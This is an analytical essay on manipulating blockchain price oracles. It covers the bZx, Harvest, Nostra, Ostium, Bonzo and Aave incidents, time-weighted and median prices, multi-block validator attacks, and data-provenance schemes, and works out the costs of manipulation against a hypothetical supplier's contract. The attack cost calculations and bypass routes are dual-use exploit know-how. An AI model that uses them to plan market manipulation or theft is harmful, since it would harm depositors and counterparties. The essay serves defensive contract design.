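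Defences aimed at flash loans would therefore not stop the issuer. Hacking Distributed's *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020), a summary of research by Qin and colleagues, asks whether exchanges should refuse money that was not in the trader's account one block earlier. An issuer that already had 118,000 dollars in its account would pass that test. The summary also proposes preventing any single transaction from pushing the price a trader pays more than 100 percent above the starting price, but the issuer pays only about 12 percent more.

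Flash loans mainly change who can attempt the manipulation. A thief with a few hundred dollars can now do what once took millions. This matters less for committing parties, since a company that can lock up 500,000 dollars can probably find another 118,000. It may have to find that money anyway, because a flash loan must be repaid within one transaction, so an issuer can't use one to trade both before and after the supplier's transaction.

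### The attacks on bZx, February 2020

bZx offered loans and borrowed-money trading. In February 2020 it suffered two attacks within four days. Both used flash loans, but only the second worked by feeding it a false price.

On 15 February, according to Qin and colleagues, the attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ether, worth about 2.6 million dollars, from dYdX. The attacker deposited 5,500 ether as collateral with the lending service Compound and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token pegged to bitcoin. The attacker then gave bZx 1,300 ether as the deposit on a much larger bet that WBTC would rise against ether. To place the bet, bZx added about 4,300 ether of its lenders' money and bought WBTC in a Uniswap pool.

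That pool held only 2,818 ether, and bZx added another 5,638, which tripled the pool's ether. By the formulas above, √*r* was 3, so the price rose ninefold and the average price over the purchase was three times the starting price. Qin and colleagues report that bZx paid 109.79 ether per WBTC, compared with a starting price of 36.55.

The attacker then sold the 112 borrowed WBTC into the same pool for 6,871 ether and repaid the flash loan. Over the next two days the attacker bought 112 WBTC at normal prices, returned them to Compound and recovered the collateral. The attacker made a profit of 1,194 ether, or about 350,000 dollars, and bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ether.

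bZx did not misread a price here. It made a terrible purchase, which left it with WBTC worth far less than the ether it had lent. Its code included a check that should have cancelled such a trade, but the code did not invoke the check properly. Quantstamp's *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks* accordingly says that this was not an oracle attack. A programmer could have prevented it by repairing the check.

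The attack of 18 February is much closer to the supplier's problem. The input was the exchange rate between ether and sUSD, another token pegged to the dollar. bZx used this rate to value sUSD that customers put up as collateral, and read it from two trading services, Uniswap and Kyber. The two sources were not fully independent, because bZx requested a price from Kyber, which in turn requested one from Uniswap (OpenZeppelin, 2020).

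The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether in a flash loan from bZx itself and spent 900 of it on sUSD through the two services. The Uniswap pool held only about 880 ether, worth some 250,000 dollars, so these purchases moved the price sharply. The apparent value of one ether fell from 268 sUSD to between 106 and 108, which made sUSD look about two and a half times as valuable as it was.

The attacker spent another 3,518 ether on sUSD from its issuer, Synthetix, where the price had not moved. The attacker then gave bZx all of the sUSD, about 1.1 million, as collateral for a loan of 6,799 ether. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had 2,381 ether left, or about 635,000 dollars. The attack took one transaction and cost 119 dollars in processing charges.

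bZx's lending rule required collateral worth one and a half times the loan, and its code applied the rule. At the manipulated price the collateral was worth about 10,100 ether, which would support a loan of roughly the size that bZx made. At the market price it was worth 4,100 ether, and the same code would have lent only about 2,700. The supplier's contract fails in the same way, by applying a sound rule to a false price.

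After samczsun's warning, bZx had added a check for suspicious gaps in prices. OpenZeppelin reports that the attacker got around it by moving prices at two sources at once and passing one of them off as a type of source the check did not cover. But it thinks the bug was arguably bZx's reliance on dubious price sources.

The attacker could have earned 4,167 ether instead of 2,381 by using better amounts, as Qin and colleagues showed on a copy of the blockchain. The transaction would still have been small enough for Ethereum to process at the time. Nobody can interfere during a transaction, so an attacker can calculate the result of every step in advance, and the program Qin and colleagues wrote to find the most profitable amounts needed only about 13 milliseconds. A supplier who estimates *c* from past attacks may therefore put it too high, since the issuer can search for a cheaper method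 than any that thieves have used so far.

### Harvest Finance, October 2020

Harvest Finance collected customers' deposits in shared funds called vaults and invested them. A customer who deposited USDC, a dollar-pegged token, received shares according to this rule:

$$\text{new shares} = \text{deposit} \times \frac{\text{existing shares}}{\text{value of the vault's assets}}$$

A customer who withdrew got the matching fraction of the vault's assets. This rule is fair if the assets are valued correctly, because someone who deposits money and immediately withdraws it gets the same amount back. But part of the vault's money was in a pool run by the exchange Curve, and Harvest valued it using that pool's prices at the moment of the deposit or withdrawal, so the attacker manipulated that valuation.

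Chen, Beillahi and Long (2022), in *FlashSyn*, go through one round of the attack, which took place on 26 October 2020. The attacker began with flash loans of 50 million USDC and 18.3 million USDT, another dollar-pegged token, and then took four steps:

1. Swap about 10.5 million dollars' worth of one token for the other in the Curve pool. This lowered the value that Harvest put on the vault's investment.
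2. Deposit 49.97 million dollars in the vault and receive 51.54 million shares, more than the deposit should have bought.
3. Reverse the swap, which restored the valuation.
4. Cash in the shares for 50.32 million dollars.

The attacker made about 347,000 dollars on the deposit and lost about 8,500 on the two swaps. The profit came from the other depositors, since the extra shares entitled the attacker to some of their money.

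Curve's pool uses a more complicated formula than the usual constant *xy*. The formula is meant for tokens that should trade one for one, so a swap moves the price much less than in an ordinary pool of the same size. In this round, the value of a vault share differed by only about 0.7 percent between the deposit and the withdrawal, which was enough because the attacker deposited 50 million dollars. The issuer can save at most the 500,000 dollars it locked up, whereas Harvest's attacker could gain more by depositing more. The flash loans therefore mattered more to the attacker than they would to the issuer, because they funded the deposit as well as the swaps.

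Harvest had tried to guard against price manipulation with a check for deviations of 3 percent, according to Oosthoek's *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021). The attacker kept each price swing to about 1 percent and repeated the cycle, which Oosthoek says multiplied the profit by 30. Published figures for the total taken differ. Harvest Finance's *fUSDC/fUSDT Economic Attack Oct 26 2020* gives 24 million dollars, while The Block's report is titled *DeFi protocol Harvest Finance exploited, attacker drained $33.8M and then returned $2.5M* (2020).

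The vault's code issued and redeemed shares as its rule required. Chen and colleagues class such weaknesses as design flaws rather than coding bugs. Oosthoek thinks Harvest could have stopped the attack by forbidding customers to deposit and withdraw in the same transaction. Oosthoek also says that using the "virtual price", a different measure that Curve already published, would have mitigated the problem. Tightening the 3 percent limit was not feasible, in Oosthoek's view, because it would have blocked honest deposits and withdrawals.

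A similar limit in the supplier's contract would catch a sudden rise from 0.40 to 0.50 dollars, which is 25 percent. The contract would then need a rule for what to do next. If that rule returned the money to the issuer, triggering the limit would benefit the issuer as much as reaching 0.50. A 3 percent limit would also miss a rise from 0.49 to 0.50 dollars, which is about 2 percent and costs the issuer about 100 dollars in the million-dollar pool.

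## Averaged prices, combined sources and thin markets

The attacks on bZx and Harvest Finance relied on prices that lasted a fraction of a second. A contract can largely ignore such prices by using a time-weighted average price (TWAP), the mean over a set window such as the last half hour. Doug Hoyte points out in *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* that a flash loan alone cannot move this average, because a false price that comes and goes within one transaction lasts zero seconds and gets zero weight.

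### Computing an average from a running total

Storing every past price on a blockchain would be expensive. In version 2 of the exchange Uniswap, each pool instead keeps one running total, *C*, and adds to it the price multiplied by the number of seconds that price lasted. *ACon²* (2022) gives the average between times *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> as

$$\frac{C_{t_1} - C_{t_0}}{t_1 - t_0}$$

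If the total is 50,000 when the window opens and the price stays at 0.40 dollars for 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the total grows by 720. The contract divides that increase by 1,800 to get an average price of 0.40 dollars. It needs only two readings of the total, however often the price changes between them.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) compares an average price with a spot price under the same attack, which pushed a pool's price for ether down to 888.89 dollars while the average stayed close to the original price. But the issuer in the running example can also try to keep the price up for the whole averaging window.

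### What a half-hour average costs the issuer

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute window covers 150 blocks. Suppose the supplier's contract averages the million-dollar pool's price at the end of each block in that window. The true price is 0.40 dollars, and the issuer needs an average of 0.50.

It could buy enough tokens to lift the price to 0.50 and try to keep it there. If arbitrageurs bring the price back to 0.40 in every block, the issuer has to buy again in every block. It loses about 12,500 dollars each time, or 1.87 million over the window, to save 500,000. (This simply multiplies the loss in one block by 150. Müller and colleagues define a cost of keeping a price distorted for several blocks but leave precise estimates to future work.)

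With an average like this and no fear of punishment, the issuer would pay the supplier at any true price below about 0.445 dollars. With a spot price, it would pay only at 0.125 dollars or less. The average is a big improvement, but the promise is still weak near the threshold. At a true price of 0.49 dollars, holding the price at 0.50 for half an hour would cost the issuer only about 15,000 dollars.

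The issuer could also put the whole distortion into one block. The 150 prices have to add up to 75 dollars, and the other 149, at 0.40 each, add up to 59.60, so the price in that block has to be 15.40. The issuer would pay about 5.2 million dollars into the pool to raise the price that far and lose about 4.4 million when arbitrageurs responded in the next block.

*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes this one-block attack and finds it cheaper than holding the price. People had assumed that the cost of manipulating an average grows in proportion to its length. The loss in a block grows roughly with the square of a small distortion but only with the square root of a very large one, so a spike is cheaper when the average has to move a long way. In this pool, with a 150-block window, a spike is cheaper for rises above about 55 percent. Doubling the average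 would cost 10.4 million dollars with a spike and 18.2 million by holding the price. The issuer's case is an exception to the paper's finding because it needs a rise of only 25 percent.

These figures all assume that somebody trades against the issuer. If nobody does, the issuer only has to buy 118,000 dollars' worth of tokens once and wait half an hour. It loses about 12,500 dollars if others eventually restore the price, or about 700 in fees if it sells the tokens back first. Averaging gives arbitrageurs time to act, and the issuer's cost depends on how often they do. They would have to restore the price about 40 times in the half hour, or once every 45 seconds, before the issuer's losses reached 500,000 dollars.

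### Arithmetic and geometric means

The calculation so far used the arithmetic mean, as version 2 of Uniswap does. Version 3 uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the prices, so one extreme price has much less influence. To raise a geometric mean of 150 prices by 25 percent with a single block, the issuer would have to multiply the price in that block by 1.25<sup>150</sup>, or about 340 trillion. In the million-dollar pool, this would take 18.5 trillion dollars.

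However, the geometric mean does not make a steady push more expensive. Holding the price at 0.50 for the whole window costs the issuer 1.87 million dollars under either mean, and that was already its cheapest option.

The arithmetic mean also treats the two parties unequally. An issuer with enough money can raise it as far as it likes by raising the price for one block. A supplier that drove the price to zero for one block would lower the average by less than one percent. The geometric mean changes by the same factor whether someone multiplies a price by ten or divides it by ten.

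### Controlling consecutive blocks

An arbitrageur can respond only if its trade gets into a block. Ethereum's validators lock up ether for the right to take turns proposing blocks, and they decide which transactions go into a block and in what order. Since September 2022 the network has picked the proposers in advance. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) explain in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* that everyone knows who will propose at least the next 32 blocks, a span of at least 6.4 minutes.

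A validator that proposes two blocks in a row can raise the price at the end of the first and lower it at the start of the second. The pool records the false price for 12 seconds, and arbitrageurs have no chance to trade in between, so the manipulator pays only the trading fees. With an arithmetic mean, this would reduce the issuer's cost of a one-block spike from 4.4 million dollars to about 31,000. The issuer would still need 5.2 million dollars to trade with, and could not get it from a flash loan because the two trades are in different blocks.

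With longer runs of blocks, the false price can be less extreme. The table gives the price the issuer would need in each block it controls, and the purchase that would produce it, in the million-dollar pool:

| False end-of-block prices, out of 150 | Price needed, arithmetic mean | Purchase | Price needed, geometric mean | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40 | 5.2 million | 140 trillion | 18.5 trillion |
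| 2 | 7.90 | 3.4 million | 7.4 million | 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.9 million | 323 | 27 million |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.2 million | 11.40 | 4.3 million |
| 30 | 0.90 | 500,000 | 1.22 | 750,000 |

(All amounts are in dollars. Creating *n* false prices in a row takes *n* + 1 blocks, because the issuer needs one more to sell.)

Adams and colleagues, who worked at Uniswap's developer, found the same steep fall in the money needed to attack a real pool. In September 2022, raising the 30-minute average in a large pool of ether and USDC by 20 percent would have taken 709 billion dollars with one false price and 978 million with two. They considered attacks on such pools unlikely, partly because a large validator would be undermining its own business. The token in the running example has a much smaller pool, and its issuer may not be a validator with a business to protect.

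ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) estimates that a validator with 0.15 percent of all staked ether, a stake then worth about 35 million dollars, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. A thief can wait for such a pair, but the issuer needs one during a particular half hour, and the chance of that is only about one in 3,000. ChainSecurity adds that the attacker needs to control only the second block if it can send its purchase to the first block's proposer without a leak. In that case, an issuer with the same stake would have about a one in five chance of proposing at least one block in the half hour.

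There is little sign that anyone systematically manipulates prices across several blocks. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (Stichler, 2025) examined about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024. Most validators leave the assembly of their blocks to specialised builders, who bid for each block in an auction. Builders won fewer long runs of blocks than chance would predict, and paid only slightly more for the later blocks in a run. If they were working across several blocks, we would expect them to win long runs unusually often and pay much more for the later blocks. One reason may be that a builder who moves a price in one block risks losing the next auction to a competitor, who then collects the profit.

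Long runs do occur, though. The longest run of blocks with the same builder and the same validator was 11, enough for ten false prices. Even under a geometric mean, these would have cost the issuer about 26,000 dollars in fees. The validator was Lido, a staking pool that Stichler counts as one entity. The data also leave out private agreements between builders and validators, and a single manipulation of a small token's price would not show up in averages over millions of blocks.

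Validators can also influence the lottery that assigns blocks. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, consider a validator assigned the last few blocks in a 32-block round. It can propose or skip each one, and each combination of choices produces a different random draw for a later round. With three blocks it can choose among eight draws, but it loses the rewards for any blocks it skips.

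The paper models oracle manipulation as a large fixed prize for getting enough blocks in a row, and finds that such prizes strengthen the incentive to bias the lottery. It calls this model stylised and agrees that systematic profit-taking across several blocks is currently weak on Ethereum. It also shows that large enough penalties for skipping turns at the end of a round could make honest behaviour close to optimal.

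Some services changed their price source without waiting for an attack. According to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, the lending service Euler moved several of its markets from averaged pool prices to Chainlink, which reports prices gathered elsewhere.

### Medians over time and limits on each change

Hoyte proposes replacing the average with the median price over the window. False prices don't affect the median until they fill half the window, so a validator with ten blocks could not move it. Once they fill half the window, the median jumps to the false price.

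A critic in the discussion of the proposal, citing Mackinga and colleagues, objects that a median halves the cost of holding a price. The issuer would have to hold the price at 0.50 for only 75 blocks, which would cost about 935,000 dollars instead of 1.87 million. The median is therefore better against a manipulator who controls a few blocks but worse against one who keeps buying. Hoyte isn't sure whether the median or the geometric mean is better overall, and his prototype computes both.

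Adams and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to limit how far the recorded price can move in one update. If each update can raise the price by a factor of at most 2.5, raising a 30-minute average by 20 percent takes about 30 false prices instead of one. They estimate that a validator would need 40 percent of the stake to expect that many in one 30-minute window. The issuer could still hold the price at 0.50, since a 25 percent rise is well below the limit.

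### Pools that empty and averages that lag

An average price is as vulnerable to withdrawals as a spot price. If nine tenths of the pool's money were withdrawn before the window opened, the 1.87 million dollars would fall to 187,000, and manipulation would be profitable again.

The cost of manipulation also depends on the prices at which the remaining money is available. The figure of 18.5 trillion dollars for a one-block spike assumes that the pool offers tokens at every price, however high. In version 3 of Uniswap, funders can confine their money to a price range, and *Oracle Manipulation 101* notes that moving a price through a region without any money in it is practically free. If this pool had its usual depth up to 0.60 dollars and nothing above, the issuer could buy every token on offer, push the price from 0.60 to 140 trillion dollars at almost no extra cost, and lose only about 41,000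 dollars when arbitrageurs brought it back. Uniswap does cap prices, but in simulations that Hoyte discusses, a one-block spike could still move a 30-minute average by up to around 70 percent, far more than the issuer needs.

This particular gap is cheap to fix. In the ether pool that Adams and colleagues studied, it cost about 70 dollars to place the money at the most extreme price the attacker had to pass through, and the attacker would have needed 45,138 ether to get past it. They calculated that adding about 1.24 million dollars across a very wide price range would make the one-block spike some 360 billion dollars more expensive. A supplier could ask for a deposit like this, but would have to make sure the issuer couldn't withdraw it.

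A longer window also raises the cost of manipulation, but as *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out, it makes the price less current. Suppose the token falls from 0.80 to 0.40 dollars ten minutes before settlement and stays there. The 30-minute arithmetic mean is still 0.67 and the median is still 0.80, so the supplier gets nothing even though nobody has manipulated the price.

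Delays like this are a serious problem for a lending service, which has to sell a borrower's collateral before it loses too much value. The supplier's contract settles only once, so the parties could agree from the start to measure the token's price over a whole day. Even a push from 0.49 to 0.50 dollars would then cost the issuer about 735,000 dollars if arbitrageurs restored the price in each of the day's 7,200 blocks, but few small tokens have arbitrageurs that active.

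### Combining several pools

A contract can also read several pools and combine their prices. The simplest ways are a mean and a median, and either can give some pools more weight than others. (For a weighted median, the contract lists the prices from lowest to highest and takes the one at which the running sum of the weights reaches one half.)

Suppose the million dollars is spread over three pools holding 600,000, 390,000 and 10,000 dollars. The table shows roughly what it would cost the issuer to raise the combined price to 0.50 dollars at a single moment, before arbitrageurs can respond. The calculation follows Müller and colleagues. "Weighted by depth" means each pool counts in proportion to the money in it.

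| How the contract combines the prices | Cost from a true price of 0.40 | Cost from a true price of 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 800 | 15,000 |
| Mean, weighted by depth | 12,500 | 153,000 |
| Median, equal weights | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Median, weighted by depth | 7,500 | 300,000 |

Equal weights are a poor choice. Under an equally weighted mean, the issuer can focus almost entirely on the tiny pool, which counts for a third of the result. Raising that pool's price by 75 percent raises the mean by 25 percent and costs less than 800 dollars. Under an equally weighted median, the issuer has to move the prices in the two smaller pools.

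Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by depth maximizes the cost of manipulating a median, whatever the size of the distortion. For a mean, they prove this only for small distortions. When the true price is 0.40, the cheapest attack on the depth-weighted mean raises the price in all three pools by 25 percent, so the issuer has to trade against the full million dollars of liquidity. A depth-weighted median is cheaper to move because the issuer needs to change the price only in the largest pool.

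For large distortions the ranking reverses, and the mean becomes cheaper to manipulate than the median. The cost of pushing a pool's price up by one more cent rises until the price has tripled, then falls. An attacker who has more than tripled one pool's price can therefore spend less by continuing to push that pool than by spreading the effort across others. When the true price is 0.125, the issuer concentrates on the smallest pool, which has 1 percent of the weight, and raises its price almost 300-fold. This costs about 153,000 dollars, half the cost of manipulating the median. As a precaution, Müller and colleagues suggest weighting a mean by the square of each pool's depth, which would reduce the smallest pool's weight in this example to about 0.02 percent.

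None of these rules makes the three pools harder to manipulate than one pool with the same million dollars, since the issuer can always move the prices in all three together. Müller and colleagues show that if arbitrageurs trade between the pools quickly enough to keep their prices equal, every reasonable rule gives the same result and only the total depth matters. Combining pools helps the supplier when it brings in money that the contract would otherwise ignore.

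A contract can also reject a price that is too far from the others. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* gives the example of ignoring a quote more than 0.3 percent above the median. But a small token may not have enough independent sources for a rule like this. *ACon²* notes that minor coins don't attract the operators who supply Chainlink's prices, and cites an attack on the lending service Inverse Finance that exploited a coin without a Chainlink price.

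### Thin markets and the Nostra loan

In a thin market, arbitrageurs may notice a wrong price but be unable to correct it. Each time they push the price from 0.50 back to 0.40 dollars, they sell the pool 264,000 tokens. Doing this in all 150 blocks would take 39.6 million tokens, about sixteen times the pool's original stock. If the issuer holds most of the supply and keeps what it buys, the arbitrageurs may run out of tokens. If they ran out after ten rounds, the issuer would have lost about 125,000 dollars, and the price would then stay at 0.50 until the window closed.

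The attack on Nostra in September 2026 was simpler still, because the attacker used a new pool and didn't have to move the existing market. The attacker used a false price for the NSTR token to borrow about 3.5 million dollars, although all the NSTR in circulation was worth only about 550,000 dollars that morning. According to Rekt, the attacker put about 1.5 SolvBTC, a bitcoin-linked token, into only one side of the new pool. The deposit appears to have led GeckoTerminal, a site that reports token prices, to use the new pool as a reference. A small purchase then raised the pool's price for NSTR from a fraction of a cent to just over 99 dollars.

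The false quote reached Nostra's oracle, run by Pragma, less than eleven minutes after an accurate quote from another source. The blended price was some 8,306 times too high. This is close to a simple midpoint if the token was really worth about 0.6 cents, since halfway between that and the false quote of 99 dollars is about 49.50 dollars. A median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is also their midpoint. With a third, accurate source, the median would have been one of the two accurate prices.

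The attacker used no flash loan. The security firm GoPlus traced the attacker's purchases of NSTR back to March and August, before the false pool existed.

On 17 September, Nostra confirmed the size of the loan, blamed a manipulated oracle price and said it had paused its lending market. It promised a full account but had not published one by 23 September. Nostra had an earlier warning than the one Pragma says it gave. In March 2025, Nostra stopped loans against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback source.

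Asymmetric Research reports that Pragma lets customers choose how to combine prices, including by median, time-weighted average or volume-weighted price. Weighting by volume would not make a price safer in a thinly traded market, because an attacker's own trade could make up most of the volume.

The case also shows a limit of weighting by depth. Müller and colleagues treat the pools and the money in them as given, but an attacker can open a pool and supply the money. A rule that favours deep pools then gives the most influence to whoever puts in the most money, even for a few minutes. If the supplier's contract relied on a price service that picks its own pools, the issuer could do what Nostra's attacker did, without trading in the million-dollar pool. To prevent this, the contract would have to name its pools or accept only those that had held enough money for some time.

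Nostra was one of several thin-market cases in 2026. *The YieldBlox $10M Oracle Heist*, by ohmygod, reports that in February an attacker raised the price of the token USTRY from about $1 to $107 on an exchange on the Stellar blockchain and borrowed more than $10 million from the lending service YieldBlox. Rekt reports that in September another attacker raised the price of the lending service Tectonic's token roughly 300-fold and borrowed $120.4 million against the token.

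The victims recovered much of the money in some of these cases, but only because people intervened. Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* describes how operators of Stellar's main validators blocked the attacker's accounts, which froze about 7.3 million dollars. Cronos, the blockchain Tectonic runs on, undid 10,961 blocks of transactions to recover 111.2 million dollars. Validators are unlikely to go that far over one supplier's claim for 500,000 dollars, especially if the issuer bought its tokens openly and the token really did trade at 0.50.

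## Data reported by services and decided by votes

The supplier could take its price from a reporting service instead of a trading pool. The service collects prices from many markets, combines them and sends the result to the blockchain with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Moving this price by trading would cost the issuer more, because it would have to move prices in many markets at once. But the price passes through several companies and machines before it reaches the contract, and someone who controls one of them may be able to change it without buying any tokens.

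### From the market to the signature

The path starts at the exchanges where people trade the token. An exchange can publish a wrong price, and so can a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell. Asymmetric Research's *All Roads Lead to Panic* explains that Pragma, the oracle in the Nostra case, takes its raw prices directly from approved exchanges and market makers. Token issuers often pay a market maker to keep their token tradable. If that market maker is also an approved reporter, the committing party is paying someone who supplies the input.

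Services usually take the median of the reports. If the token's true price is 0.40 dollars and there are seven reporters, the issuer needs four of them to lift the median to the threshold of 0.50. If the price is already near the threshold, it may need only one. Suppose the seven honest reports would be 0.495, 0.496, 0.498, 0.499, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.503 dollars. The median is 0.499, and the supplier gets its money. If the issuer controls the lowest reporter and has it report 10 dollars instead, the median becomes 0.500 and the money goes back to the issuer.

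Seven reporters are also less reliable than they seem if they all copy the same exchange. To check this, the supplier would have to find out where each one gets its numbers.

A service can also report an outdated price without anyone lying. To save on fees, many services publish a new price only when the market has moved by some percentage or a set time has passed. If the last published price was 0.502 dollars and the service ignores moves of less than 1 percent, the token can fall to 0.498 dollars and the contract will still read 0.502.

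A failure somewhere on this early part of the path affected Vesu, a lending service that takes its prices from Pragma. According to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026), Pragma briefly supplied wrong prices on 4 September 2026. Vesu's contracts then liquidated 47 loans, letting others take the borrowers' collateral to repay the debts. The liquidations involved about 3 million dollars in collateral. Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended, and began working with Pragma and others to recover the money.

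A loan like this includes a promise to return the borrower's collateral after repayment, as long as the collateral stays valuable enough in the meantime. The 47 borrowers lost that protection because of a number they had no part in producing. Vesu blamed an upstream fault, so there may not have been a manipulator.

OpenZeppelin (2025), which audited Vesu's code a year earlier, described prices computed as the median of several sources, with checks on how many sources had reported and how recently. ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit* covers similar settings, which can differ between assets. Such checks can reject a price that is old or has too few sources, but they can't detect that a recent price with enough sources is wrong. OpenZeppelin listed the correct operation of the oracle, which later failed, among the assumptions on which Vesu's security depended.

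### A valid signature on a false price

Once the service has a price, it signs the price with its key. The signature shows which key approved the price and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the price was correct when it was signed.

Ostium, an exchange for bets on the prices of assets such as gold, shares and bitcoin, lost 23.75 million dollars this way on 15 July 2026. Most of these assets don't trade on a blockchain, so there is no pool to read prices from. According to Rekt's *Ostium*, the company built its own price feed, which writes a price to the blockchain only when a trade needs one. In the incident report covered in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), Ostium said an attacker had gained access to its systems outside the blockchain and used them to submit false bitcoin prices. The attacker first tested this with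 a 100-dollar position, which made about 898 dollars in profit, and then repeated it with far larger sums.

DeFiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* found the false prices in the public trading records. The attacker had opened a bet on bitcoin at 5,000 dollars and closed it near 60,000. The exchange's shared vault, funded by investors who take the other side of customers' bets, paid the difference. The prices were clearly absurd, but the records could not show how the attacker had delivered them, because a stolen key, a newly registered reporter and a missing check would all have looked much the same. Rekt's account adds that the signature on the false reports belonged to a signer that Ostium's contract recognised.

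Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts. It was the victim of the attack, because its own investors lost the money. If the issuer in the running example ran the price service, it could do what Ostium's attacker did without breaking into anything, and the supplier would see only a correctly signed price.

Requiring signatures from several organisations makes this harder. OpenZeppelin's *lessons from kelpdao hack* discusses an attack on a system that relied on a single verifier to confirm messages between blockchains. The attacker had compromised only the data that this verifier relied on, so requiring a second, independent verifier to agree would have stopped the attack. OpenZeppelin also passes on the advice that no single entity should control all the operators. If the issuer owned three of five signers, it could satisfy a "three signatures out of five" rule by itself.

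Someone also has to deliver the signed price, and a party that does so has some power even if it can't forge a price. Suppose the service signs a price every second, and the contract accepts any price less than five minutes old from anyone. The issuer then has 300 genuine prices to choose from. If the token has been trading around 0.49 dollars and touched 0.50 for one second, the issuer submits the 0.50 price. The contract can prevent this by accepting only the first price signed after the settlement time and letting either party submit it.

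### The verifier and the contract's own checks

Next, a program on the blockchain called the verifier checks the signature before any other contract can use the price. A flaw in the verifier lets in prices that no reporter sent.

Bonzo Lend, a lending service on the Hedera blockchain, used a verifier supplied by the oracle company Supra. According to Bonzo's preliminary report, as described in The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a few dollars, on 10 July 2026 and then submitted a price for SAUCE roughly a trillion times too high. The price's signature was plainly invalid, but the verifier accepted it because of an error in its signature check. Within seconds the attacker borrowed other tokens worth about $9.05 million.

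The holder of a second account borrowed about another $1 million at the same false price, then told Bonzo they would return the money. The correct price came back after 45 minutes, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes later. Supra has since repaired the verifier. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bonzo Lend exploited for $9 million in oracle attack* reports that Bonzo promised to reimburse its users with help from the Hedera Foundation.

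The attacker did not have to steal a key or trade, so *c* was close to zero, and no study of the SAUCE market would have revealed that. Whether the fault lay in the code or in an input depends on whether one counts the verifier as part of the code. The verifier had a bug, but for Bonzo's lending contract the price was an outside fact. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) places the failure in the infrastructure around the service and not in its core logic. A supplier who read only the contract holding the 500,000 dollars would miss a bug like this, and may not be able to read the verifier as well. Bonzo said it could describe the flaw only because Supra's fix had made the contract's behaviour open to inspection.

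After the verifier checks a price, the contract can apply a final check of its own. Even a crude one, such as refusing a price a thousand times higher than the previous one, would have stopped the loans at Bonzo. But somebody also has to set the numbers used in this check.

On 10 March 2026, an oracle update caused the lending service Aave to undervalue wstETH, a token that represents ether locked up to help run Ethereum and slowly becomes worth more ether as rewards accumulate. Aave caps the token's exchange rate to stop anyone inflating it. The cap starts from a stored rate and allows for some growth since a stored date. According to the *Post-Mortem* by Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, nobody had updated the stored rate for more than a year. It needed to rise by 6.1 percent, but the contract allowed a change of only 3 percent at a time. The update raised the rate by the 3 percent allowed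 but set the date as though the whole rise had gone through, so the cap came out below the token's real value.

The error was about 2.85 percent. It led Aave to liquidate 34 accounts holding about $26 million of wstETH, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). Chaos Labs accepted responsibility, and Aave's treasury was to cover any compensation that recovered funds did not. Some users wanted liquidations to pause whenever the price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to be below the current rate to reject a manipulated one.

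An issuer could exploit such a safeguard by proposing that the contract ignore any fall of more than 20 percent in a day, ostensibly to protect against faulty data. If the token then dropped from 0.60 to 0.40 dollars in an afternoon, the contract would reject the new price, keep using 0.60 and return the money to the issuer. The supplier would lose the guarantee in the kind of crash it was worried about.

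The contract also needs a rule for when no price arrives. Asymmetric Research found that a missing check in Pragma's code would have let anyone permanently disable its main price feeds for about ten cents each. Pragma fixed the flaw after a private report from the researchers, whose main concern was that lending services would have been unable to liquidate bad loans. If the supplier's contract returned the deposit whenever the feed failed, the issuer could have escaped a 500,000-dollar debt for ten cents. Paying the supplier by default would instead give the supplier a reason to disable the feed, so a safer rule would keep the money locked and use a second source.

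Many contracts have an administrator who can replace the price source in case the service shuts down. If the issuer has that power, it can wait until the day of settlement and switch to a source it controls, which makes everything earlier on the path irrelevant. The supplier should insist that any switch also require its approval.

### Proving where the data came from

Some of these steps exist only because a blockchain can't check whether a reporter copied a number faithfully. An ordinary secure web connection doesn't solve this. When a browser loads a page, it and the server set up shared secret keys, which the browser uses to check that nobody altered the page on the way. Because both sides hold the same keys, the browser's owner could invent a page and mark it just as convincingly as the server would have.

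*Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) gets around this with special hardware. The program that fetches the page runs in an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor produces an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running inside. A contract can then accept the data by relying on the processor instead of the owner's honesty. In 2018 researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that extracted the secret keys Intel's chips use to sign such attestations.

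*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2020) needs no special hardware and no change to the website. It splits the key for checking the page between the user and an oracle. The user must commit to the server's reply before getting the oracle's half of the key, and so can't substitute a forged reply afterward. The user can then prove a single fact about the page, for instance that a balance exceeds some amount, while keeping the rest private. One of the paper's applications, a binary option, closely resembles the supplier's contract. It pays one side or the other depending on whether an asset's price is above an agreed level.

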